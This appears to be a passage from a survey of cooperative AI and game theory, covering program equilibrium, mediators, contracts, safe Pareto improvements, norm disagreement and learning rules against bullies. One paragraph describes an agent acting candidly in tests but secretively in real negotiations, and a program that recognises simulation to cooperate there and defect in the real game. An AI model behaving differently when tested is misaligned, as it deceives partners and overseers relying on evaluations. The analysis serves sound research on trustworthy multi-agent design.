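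*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks these results with the proof assistant Lean and settles an open question about the burden of proof. One program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent cooperates unless it finds a proof that the first program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the paper shows that two programs related in this way must choose opposite actions. The first program cannot be exploited, so it defects and the second cooperates, whatever the limit on the proof search. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates by default can therefore receive a payoff of 0.

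Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. Oesterheld likens this program to tit-for-tat.

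If ε were 0, two copies would simulate each other forever. At ε = 0.01, each level of simulation has a one in 100 chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 99 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on outward until both real programs cooperate. With the payoffs used here, no player can gain by submitting a different program as long as ε is at most 1/3.

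Against a program that always defects, the simulator still cooperates 1% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.99 and the defector's is 1.04. In general, the simulator's expected payoff is at most ε below the security level, which makes it epsilon-safe, and it doesn't need a long interaction to make this small risk worthwhile. A smaller ε requires more computation, because cutting ε to a tenth makes the average chain of simulations about ten times as long.

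Programs of different designs can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose a simulator meets a program that looks for proofs. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, the other program finds it and cooperates, and the simulator copies that move. The statement that the simulator cooperates would therefore be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem applies again. Both designs also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though they could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), but such cooperation does no harm to an agent that only wants good outcomes and protection from exploiters.

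With three players, each simulated program simulates two others. At ε = 0.01, this adds 1.98 new simulations on average, so their number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop. The programs can then support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could hold them to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that copy tests can.

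### Contracts with side payments

Mediators and programs leave the original game's payoffs unchanged. A contract, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it in *CoopEval*, changes them through payments between the players that depend on what each one does. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating then yields 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The contract makes cooperation strictly dominant and raises the security level from 1 to 3.

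Payments can also enable deals that no mediator could arrange. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can either take 1 for itself or give it up so that the other can get 10. Without payments, the first player takes the 1. If the second promises to pay 5, both end up with 5.

Promises that players make separately are less reliable at producing cooperation. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which each player can make binding promises of payment before play starts. According to Tewolde and colleagues, they found in 2005 that such unilateral promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

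Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both promises stand, cooperation is dominant, the payments cancel out and each player gets 3. But player one can do better by promising player two 2.2 if both cooperate, and 1.1 if player two cooperates while player one defects. Player two is still bound by its own promise of 2.5. If player one cooperates, player two gets 2.7 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. If player one defects, player two gets 1.1 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Player two therefore cooperates in either case, so player one defects and gets 3.9, while player two gets 1.1.

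Player two still gets more than its security level, but far less than a fair share. Since player two has the same temptation, the two generous promises are not an equilibrium. In one remedy from later work, a contract takes effect only once the players have accepted it.

### Adding a good equilibrium and excluding the bad ones

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers several of these devices. If all the players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, that outcome can also arise in equilibrium once there is a mediator, a contract or enough repetition. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the social dilemmas they study, everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove the corresponding result for program games, where every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise is still an equilibrium.

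The surviving bad equilibrium is much less of a threat under some devices than under others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who doubts that its partner will cooperate has a reason to defect. With the mediator, a player who delegates does no worse than by defecting, even if the other player declines to delegate. Any chance that the other will delegate therefore makes delegating the better choice, and mutual defection survives only between players who are certain that the other won't delegate.

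The guarantee is weaker in program games, where a copy test is safe but not weakly dominant. Someone could submit a program that cooperates only with programs that always defect, and the copy test would do worse against it than plain defection would.

Excluding a bad equilibrium usually requires changing the payoffs. In the stag hunt, a wealthy sponsor could promise 3.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag would then pay 4 if the other player also hunted stag and 3.5 otherwise, while hunting hare would pay only 3. Both players would therefore hunt stag, and the sponsor would pay nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a reliable sponsor can make an outcome dominant at no cost exactly when it is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the sponsor would have to pay each cooperator at least 2. The minimum total of 4 equals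 the players' combined gain from cooperating.

A mediator and a sponsor can do more together than either can alone. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that, in a large class of games that includes all symmetric ones, the combination can make joint delegation dominant at no cost and bring about the outcome with the highest minimum payoff. In Chicken, for example, if only one driver delegates, the mediator could go straight on that driver's behalf, while the sponsor promises the driver 9 as compensation for a crash. The driver who delegated then gets −1 from a crash, no worse than from swerving. If both drivers delegate, both swerve and the sponsor pays nothing. But a driver who goes straight out of malice or by mistake can still cause a crash that the sponsor has to pay for, so the sponsor now bears the risk of exploitation instead of the driver who delegated.

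According to Tewolde and colleagues, some kinds of contract rule out every outcome with less than the highest total payoff, but still allow the players to share the gain very unequally.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Delegating is risk-free only if the mediator follows its published rule. If the mediator has a 1% chance of cooperating by mistake for a lone delegator, a delegator who meets a defector expects 0.99 instead of 1, the same small loss as Oesterheld's program. Delegating gains 2 when the other player also delegates, so it is still worthwhile if the other player delegates with a probability above about one in 200. A corrupt mediator that always cooperates for a lone delegator would leave the delegator with 0 against a defector.

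An honest mediator that misjudges what the players want does less damage, because they can decline to use it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) reports experiments in which results fell back to roughly the level without a mediator when the mediator had a wrong model of the players' preferences.

Program equilibrium requires each player to see what the other's program will really do. Duclaux and colleagues examine games where players see only part of this. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the equilibria that don't involve randomising produce the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

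Testing an agent from outside may not prevent this. A company could let its partner try out its purchasing agent on sample negotiations, and the agent could be candid in every test but secretive in the real negotiation. Testing deters this only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real negotiation. Simulation has the same limitation, because a program that recognised a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

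A program's partial view of its opponent can still be useful if it reflects the opponent's behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies programs that see only a single number measuring how similar they are. Such a program can cooperate with near-copies as well as exact ones. In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. But partial information weakens the protection against exploiters. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of the proof-based program that cooperates when it considers a cooperative opponent likely enough. Its actual opponent may still be a defector, so the original guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

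Contracts depend on someone noticing a breach and collecting the payment. With the penalty of 3 described above, cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice only if defection is detected at least two-thirds of the time. A purchasing agent that overstates its company's storage costs may well be caught less often than that. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but only up to the amount the defector can pay. Some benefits also can't be transferred between players. Tewolde and colleagues mention objects with sentimental value, which would be worth much less to whoever received them as compensation.

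All of these devices also require some agreement about which commitment to use. If two honest mediators offer the same rule for the prisoner's dilemma and each player delegates to a different one, each mediator has only one delegator and defects, so both players get 1. Programs that simulate each other or prove things about each other avoid this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is clear what cooperating means. In other games, the players may want different things from a commitment. For example, two purchasing agents might each propose a trustworthy mediator that sends the goods to that agent's own company's warehouse. If neither accepts the other's mediator, both companies pay the list price. Tewolde and colleagues call finding a good mediator or contract the critical task, and in their experiments language models propose candidates and vote on them.

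## When there are several good outcomes: flexible agents and stubborn ones

Two purchasing agents who each insist on their own mediator both want a joint order, and neither wants to cheat. They disagree only about which of two good deals to make, but they can end up with neither. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that agents in this position face a tradeoff, because an agent that can cooperate with partners who have different ideas of a good outcome is also easier to exploit. Being exploited here means getting less than a fair share, and the two sides can reasonably disagree about what is fair.

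### Fairness with more than one answer

Their main example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky. If the friends go to Bach together, the Bach lover gets 4 and the Stravinsky lover gets 1. If they go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives the higher minimum (2 against 1). A coin toss that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, a welfare function that the mathematician John Nash proposed. So three impartial principles lead to three different outcomes. In the symmetric version of the game, the coin toss satisfies all three.

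Impartiality does rule out some demands. Suppose one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). The second player therefore can't justify demanding 11 on impartial grounds, whereas each player in the friends' game can justify their preferred outcome that way.

Choosing by the total or the minimum also requires a common scale for the two friends' payoffs. If the Stravinsky lover's payoffs were four times as large, Bach would give each friend 4, while Stravinsky would give the Bach lover 2 and the Stravinsky lover 8. Stravinsky would then have the highest total and Bach the highest minimum. A player who knows which rule the other side uses may therefore gain by misreporting how much is at stake. The Nash product is highest for the coin toss on either scale.

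### A ceiling for stubborn agents

Suppose two developers train agents separately, and the Bach lover's agent learns its part in the Bach equilibrium while the Stravinsky lover's agent learns its part in the Stravinsky equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues show that when these agents meet, each gets at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria, which is 2 for the Bach lover and 1 for the Stravinsky lover.

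The proof uses only the definition of equilibrium. When the Bach lover's partner is playing the Stravinsky equilibrium, the Bach lover would get 2 by going along. By the definition of equilibrium, no other strategy can do better against that partner, so the Bach lover gets at most 2 by insisting on Bach. Likewise, when the Stravinsky lover's partner is playing the Bach equilibrium, the Stravinsky lover would get 1 by going along, and so gets at most 1 by insisting on Stravinsky.

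This argument works when each player plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers. Stastny and colleagues state the limit without that condition, but the limit can fail when the condition isn't met. For example, in one version of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve lose 0.1 each. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium the other prefers, both swerve and get −0.1, which is better than the −1 that each gets in their worse equilibrium.

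Stubborn agents can also fall far short of the ceiling. In a repeated game, an agent may punish any departure from its own norm. The Bach lover's agent can do this by going to Bach whatever the other agent does, and the Stravinsky lover's agent can do the same with Stravinsky. If both do this, they get 0 in every round, because each treats the other's choice as a defection.

A more accommodating agent avoids this clash, but only its partner gets more than the ceiling. Suppose the Bach lover's agent prefers Bach but joins any partner who insists on Stravinsky. With a stubborn partner, both now get 2, which is the Bach lover's ceiling but twice the Stravinsky lover's. A partner who would have settled for Bach and a payoff of 1 can also get 2 by insisting, so Bach is no longer an equilibrium outcome. To keep its preferred equilibrium, an agent has to ensure that its partner gets no more by insisting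 than by going along, which holds an insisting partner to the ceiling.

The exploited agent still gets more than its security level, the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. The Bach lover's security level is 4/3, which it can secure by choosing Bach one time in three, and the Stravinsky lover's is 2/3. An accommodating Bach lover gets 2. Two stubborn agents who refuse an unequal share each get 0, which is below both security levels.

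### Insisting and yielding as a game of Chicken

Each developer can decide before deployment whether its agent will insist or yield. Two yielding agents could choose concerts at random until they meet, then stay with that choice. On average, they miss each other for one round before meeting, and they are equally likely to settle on either concert.

| | Stravinsky lover insists | Stravinsky lover yields |
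|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bach lover yields** | 2, 2 | about 3, 1.5 |

An agent does better to yield if the other insists and to insist if the other yields, as in the game of Chicken. There are two equilibria in which one side insists and the other yields, but choosing between them means choosing between Bach and Stravinsky, which was the original disagreement. In another equilibrium, each side insists with probability 1/3. Both then insist one time in nine, and their payoffs average 2.67 and 1.33, less than if both had yielded.

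A developer does best with a stubborn agent if the developer thinks the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If both developers think this and choose stubborn agents, neither agent yields and both get nothing.

Committing first can help. If a driver in Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. Clifton warns of "commitment races", in which AI systems or their operators hurry to bind themselves before a rival does. Transparency helps a player notice a rival's commitment in time, but it can also encourage these races, because players have little reason to commit unless their rivals can see it.

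The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a race of this kind in its 2026 research agenda. Two systems each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if it discovered that their demands conflicted, but a rival that knew of the promise would have an incentive to demand more.

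### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues tested separately trained agents in four games. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the repeated version of the friends' game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step on the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but one agent gains more from it. Under a norm that gives weight to equality, the agent that gains less can sometimes take a disagreement coin.

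The experiments used two training methods, LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one strategy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner seems to defect. Some of its agents maximized the total payoff, and others maximized the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same norm and steeply when their norms differed. In the asymmetric Coin Game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at equality for defection and punished it.

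Stastny and colleagues then built a "norm-adaptive" version, which has a list of acceptable norms instead of one. When its partner departs from the current norm, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another norm on the list. If so, it picks a norm from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no norm on the list. The table gives the scores for the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

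| First agent's norm | Partner maximizes the total | Partner penalizes inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalizes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Every pairing with at least one adaptive agent scored 0.69 or more. Different norms caused a collapse in only one of the two rigid pairings, which scored 0.12, while the reverse pairing scored 0.92. The first pairing probably failed because each agent held the norm that favoured itself. In the reverse pairing, each held the norm that favoured its partner, so neither did anything the other would punish.

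The scores measure whether the agents cooperated, not who gained. An agent that accepts either norm ends up following the inequality norm whenever its partner accepts nothing else. A longer list of norms never hurts against a partner whose norms are fixed, but it becomes a weakness once the other developer knows about it and can respond by training a stubborn agent. The experiments also made adaptation fairly easy, since the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers wrote the list of norms by hand. Even so, agents in the repeated friends' game failed to coordinate when their lists had no norm in common.

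### Settling the matter in advance

Developers could agree on a norm before deployment. In an overview of its earlier work, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers coordinate on the standards their agents will use in bargaining. Agreement is easiest before developers know whom their agents will represent. A developer whose agent is equally likely to represent either friend expects a payoff of 2.5 under the highest-total rule and 2 under the highest-minimum rule, so both developers should favour the highest-total rule. Once a developer knows that its agent will always represent the Stravinsky lover, it will prefer the highest-minimum rule.

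A coin toss doesn't require the two sides to agree on whether to maximize the total or the minimum payoff, but both must see the coin, be bound by the result and accept the odds. Either side may refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a player in Chicken who expects to get their way sees no benefit in a fair lottery. In the friends' game, either side would rather insist than toss a coin if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to yield. Players also have a reason to feign such confidence, since it may win them better odds.

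The odds can instead reflect what would happen without an agreement. Clifton takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, one country would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 3. Fighting then yields 4 and 0 on average. If both countries trust a simulator that gives the same 70% chance, they can let it award the territory and get 7 and 3 on average. The stronger country keeps its advantage, which removes one reason for it to object, but the two countries have to agree on the probability.

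### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that don't require such an estimate. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, no matter how they would have played the original.

In their example, two countries claim a desert with oil under it. If both invade, they fight a war and get −3 each. If one invades and the other only defends its borders, the invader gets 2 and the other 0. If both defend, each gets 1. A country can also go without an army and send its leader to make a claim, but neither country would do this alone, because an armed rival would overrun it.

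Each government leaves the decision to a representative. The governments jointly instruct their representatives to raise no army, to choose only between claiming the desert and not claiming it, and to treat two rival claims as if they were as bad as war. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. Where they would have gone to war, they instead make rival claims without armies, which is actually worth 1 to each country. The other results stay the same.

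If both sides would have played the symmetric equilibrium, each would have invaded with probability 1/4, and the agreement raises their average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither government needs to know this to see that the agreement cannot leave it worse off. But both need to be confident that their representatives will play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government's instruction must also be binding and conditional on the other's, like the programs that check each other's code.

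The method relies on harmless actions that can stand in for dangerous ones, and the two friends have no such actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a variant in which players first play a "token game", whose moves matter only because the players have agreed what to do after each result. To preserve the original incentives, the token game may only shift or stretch each player's scale of payoffs. This rules out any improvement in the friends' game. Neither (4, 1) nor (2, 2) can get better for one friend without getting worse for the other, so both must stay the same. Fixing two points on each friend's scale fixes the whole scale, so the payoff for a mismatch must stay at 0.

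Payments between the friends make an improvement possible, but only for the Bach lover. When the token game comes out as Stravinsky, they can go to Bach and have the Bach lover pay the Stravinsky lover 1, for payoffs of 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 2. A mismatch can give them 2 and 0 instead of 0 and 0. The Stravinsky lover neither gains nor loses by signing. That friend's payoff of 1 from Bach cannot change, and because it lies between the other two payoffs, 0 and 2, stretching or shrinking the scale would lower one of them.

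Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe how both friends can gain by bringing in an outside investor. The friends agree to always go to Bach, for a total of 5, and to make payments so that each ends up with their payoff from the token game. The investor gets whatever is left over, which is nothing if the token game ends in Bach, 1 if it ends in Stravinsky and 5 if it ends in a mismatch. If the friends would have played the equilibrium in which both choose at random, a mismatch has probability 5/9 and Stravinsky 2/9, so the investor's claim is worth 3 on average. If the investor pays that price and the friends split it equally, their average payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17. The investor must have no influence on how the friends play, and the friends must not learn the price until they have finished, since it could affect what they expect of each other.

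A game may have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld computed safe improvements for random games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Payments made safe improvements considerably more common but also tended to make the choice among them more contentious, because money can move gains from one player to the other.

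### A floor under failed negotiations

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this disagreement. In its version of a program game, each program makes its usual demand but also has a list of outcomes it would accept if the demands clashed, and the list can depend on the other program. If the two lists overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap.

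A player might worry that offering a fallback encourages the other side to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore consider fallbacks that give the other side no more than its worst Pareto-optimal payoff, which is what it would get by conceding completely. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, adding these fallbacks never lowers a player's expected payoff. If both players add them, each is sure of at least its own worst Pareto-optimal payoff. For the friends, these payoffs are 2 and 1, which they would get from a lottery with equal chances of Bach, Stravinsky and separate concerts.

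This floor is the same pair of payoffs as the ceiling for stubborn agents, so renegotiation raises them from 0 to the most they could have hoped for without giving way. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may still fail to improve on the floor, even with further rounds of renegotiation. A coin toss would do better, giving the friends 3 and 1.5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side gets less than it would from the deal you consider fair. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, your partner thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, and both get 8 without a deal. Under the rule, you would refuse 11 and 13, since accepting would reward your partner for a self-serving idea of fairness. But you could accept 10 and 11, because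 your partner would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The same rule would let the friends settle just below 2 and 1.

Settling for less than the floor looks wasteful, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed giving each player exactly what the other considers fair, which would be 2 and 1 for the friends. Others objected that a player would then lose nothing by making excessive demands.

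The table of insisting and yielding shows that making a clash less harmful can leave both players worse off if it makes them more stubborn. If a clash gives the two friends 2, 1 instead of 0, 0, insisting is never worse than yielding for either friend and is better whenever the other yields. If both therefore insist, they get 2 and 1, which is less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they averaged in the equilibrium where a clash gave them both 0.

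The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a version of this problem in the algorithm of DiGiovanni and colleagues, which offers its fallback even to a partner that has raised its demands. Making the offer conditional should fix this, though the group has not yet confirmed it formally. Under one proposed condition, a player gets the fallback only if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side offered no fallback. Each side would then have to verify both what the other's agent demands and what it would have demanded without the offer.

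## Why no learning rule suits every partner

Mediators, contracts and fallback offers all require one side to verify something about the other. A purchasing agent usually can't do that with an unfamiliar company, but if the two companies trade for years, it can watch how the other agent behaves and adjust. Ideally it would learn to cooperate with willing partners, get the best results it can from predictable ones and protect itself from the rest. Learning rules can do this for limited classes of partner but not for all of them, and the difficulty arises even with partners who want exactly what the learner wants.

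### Three demands on a learner

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), Powers and Shoham set three requirements for such an agent. Against an opponent from a chosen target class, its average payoff should be close to that of the best reply to that opponent. Against any opponent, its average payoff should be close to its security level. When it plays a copy of itself, the two should reach an efficient outcome. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (2006), Powers, Shoham and Vu extended these requirements to games with more than two players and called the result guarded optimality.

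Both papers give algorithms that meet all three demands when the target class consists of stationary opponents, who choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. The number of rounds the learner needs grows only moderately with the size of the game and the accuracy required.

Stationary opponents are a poor target for a learner meant to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to all of them is to defect, because nothing the learner does changes their behaviour. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and remembers only one round. Powers and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm for opponents whose choices depend on the last k rounds. This algorithm must observe how the opponent acts after each possible sequence of k rounds. With two actions per player, there are four such sequences for k = 1, 1,024 for k = 5 and over a million for k = 10. The learner can't safely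 skip any, because an opponent might cooperate after only one of them.

### Partners who are hard to win over

Exploring a partner's reactions can also do permanent damage. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example with two possible partners, both playing a form of grim trigger. Each cooperates until the learner makes a move it treats as wrong, and the two differ on which first move is wrong. The learner could get 2 per round from either partner if it knew which one it had. If a wrong first move permanently reduces its payoff to 1 per round, the best it can do is toss a fair coin for its first move, for an expected average of 3/2. A better learning rule wouldn't help, because the learner has to move before the partner has revealed anything.

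Powers and colleagues describe a similar pair of opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One, grim trigger, cooperates until the learner first defects, and the other cooperates until the learner first cooperates. The researchers propose judging a learner only by what it can still achieve after an initial period of exploration. This makes the three demands consistent, but a learner that defects against grim trigger while exploring then passes the test with only the payoff for mutual defection.

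The main theorem of Loftin and Oliehoek shows that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with all partners who would cooperate if the learner committed to a suitable strategy. The result doesn't depend on the learner making a single unforgivable mistake. An adaptive partner can keep lengthening the trial period it requires, so the learner never finds out what payoff commitment would have brought.

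Suppose two purchasing agents exchange orders in either an old data format or a new one. If both use the old format, each gets 1, and if both use the new one, each gets 2. If their formats differ, both get 0. One possible partner can only use the old format. Another is cautious, and switches to the new format once the learner has used it without a break for the latest tenth of all the rounds so far, subject to a minimum number of rounds that the learner doesn't know. A learner that starts using the new format after 1,000 rounds would have to persist for about 111 more, and one that starts after 100,000 rounds, for about 11,100 more.

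With the partner who can't switch, the learner should use the old format nearly all the time, so its trials of the new one must take up a shrinking share of the rounds. But such a learner may never satisfy the cautious partner. The two partners act identically until the switch, so the learner treats the cautious one as unable to switch and gets 1 per round instead of 2. If it keeps making trials long enough to satisfy the cautious partner, then with the partner who can't switch, it has lost at least a tenth of its possible earnings by the end of each trial. Some other partner might require a fifth of all the rounds, or half, and the longer trials would lose the learner even more.

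The two agents in this game have identical payoffs, and neither can gain by misleading the other. They miss the better equilibrium, but neither is exploited in any of the four senses, since each gets 1, which is above the security level of 2/3.

### What regret guarantees leave open

Many learning algorithms guarantee a limit on external regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm keeps this amount small relative to the number of rounds, whatever the other player does. In the long run, its average payoff is therefore at least about its security level.

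The condition that the other player's moves stay fixed rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as it did for the method of Müller and colleagues. Powers and colleagues point out that a no-regret learner must defect almost all the time even against tit-for-tat, so it gets about 1 point per round instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating.

A no-regret learner is also easy to lead. In a version of Chicken, each player can dare or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither yields, both get 0. Against a bully who always dares, yielding is the best action, so the learner learns to yield and the bully gets 4. This is the bully's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other plays a best reply. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*,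 explain that a strategic player can get at least their Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

A strategic player can gain even more against some no-regret learners. Common algorithms mostly choose whichever action would have earned the most so far, so they react slowly, and the strategic player can exploit this. In the following game, the strategic player chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

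| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. Committing to a fixed strategy can't produce this outcome, because Right is a best reply for the learner only if the strategic player chooses Up at least half the time. The strategic player then averages at most 0 against Right, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

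Now suppose the strategic player plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. Left stays ahead for another 50 rounds, and Right then leads for the remaining 450 because Middle catches up only at the end. The strategic player gets 2 in each of those 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the game.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action played throughout would have earned more, so its external regret is 0. But it would have gained 450 by playing Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by replacing every use of each action with some other action. Brown and colleagues note that if a learner keeps its swap regret low, a strategic player can't do better in the long run than by committing to a fixed strategy.

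However, low swap regret does not guarantee a fair share. In Chicken, a learner with low swap regret still yields to the bully, who only has to play a fixed strategy. Brown and colleagues also show that when two such learners play almost any game whose equilibria all require at least one player to randomise, at least one of them could do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

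The protection is also weaker for several learners who face the same strategic player, such as sellers on a platform whose owner sets the rules. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers even if each keeps its own swap regret low. The paper constructs algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium every round. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithms can combine this joint protection with low regret in all games.

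### Learners with private information

A learner's choices can also reveal private information that a partner can exploit. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies learners that have such information, for example how much they would pay for a component. Suppose a supplier offers one component per round to a buyer who values it at either 4 or 6, and the supplier doesn't know which. The supplier starts by charging 5. A buyer with a value of 6 soon learns to buy, and a buyer with a value of 4 soon learns not to. The supplier then charges 5.99 if the buyer has been buying and 3.99 if not, and the buyer learns to accept because a gain of 0.01 is better than nothing.

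Okumura proves that a strategic seller can take almost all the gain from any no-regret learner in this way, even one with low swap regret. The buyer never falls below its security level of 0, but gets almost none of the joint gain. If the two values were equally likely and the supplier had to charge a single price, that price would be 4, and a buyer with a value of 6 would keep 2 per round.

Okumura's remedy is for the buyer to test whether the supplier's terms are stable. The algorithm first tries every action equally often, in an order that doesn't depend on the buyer's value. It then settles on the action that earned the most and stops buying permanently if later results differ too much from those of the trial. A supplier that knows this does better by keeping its terms steady, and the buyer's long-run gain is at least what it would get under the supplier's most profitable fixed terms.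 The algorithm also performs well with suppliers whose terms are stable. But a supplier whose prices drift for innocent reasons may trigger the same permanent boycott, and both sides then lose their future trade.

### Refusing to yield to a bully

Powers and colleagues saw that their requirement that a learner get at least its security level invites bullying. In Chicken, a learner facing a player who always dares can get its security level of 1 only by yielding. An opponent who knows the learner has this guarantee should therefore always dare. In the 2004 tests, Powers and Shoham's algorithm always yielded to a bullying strategy.

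DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, designed LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), an algorithm that adapts to its opponent without making bullying profitable. Its standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In Chicken, the players reach this solution by letting a public coin toss decide who yields, and each gets 2.5 on average. LAFF has a different target for each class of opponent.

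| Opponent | Behaviour | LAFF's target |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds | The best reply's payoff, if this is high enough to count as fair |
| Unconditional follower | Learns a best reply to steady behaviour, however unequal the result | The most LAFF can get by leading |
| Conditional follower | Does the same, but only if the result is fair | The fair payoff |
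| Adversary | Can do anything | The security level |

LAFF starts with an ambitious target and switches to a less ambitious one when its average payoff falls too far short. If even the best reply to a bounded-memory opponent would yield less than LAFF's standard of fairness, LAFF stops adapting and plays its part in the fair solution, punishing departures if necessary. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall from its target grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The average shortfall per round therefore falls by a factor of about ten when the game is 1,000 times longer. They also prove that an exploitative bounded-memory opponent cannot average noticeably more than its fair payoff if LAFF can enforce the fair solution.

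Against a bully in Chicken, LAFF eventually dares in about half the rounds. The bully then averages 2, less than the 2.5 it could have earned by taking turns, but LAFF averages only 0.5, half its security level. LAFF gives up the most basic protection against exploitation to keep the bully from getting more than a fair share. The theorem therefore guarantees the security level only against adversaries who would earn less than their fair payoff if LAFF played safe. LAFF also bullies an unconditional follower in Chicken, earning 4 and leaving the follower 1.

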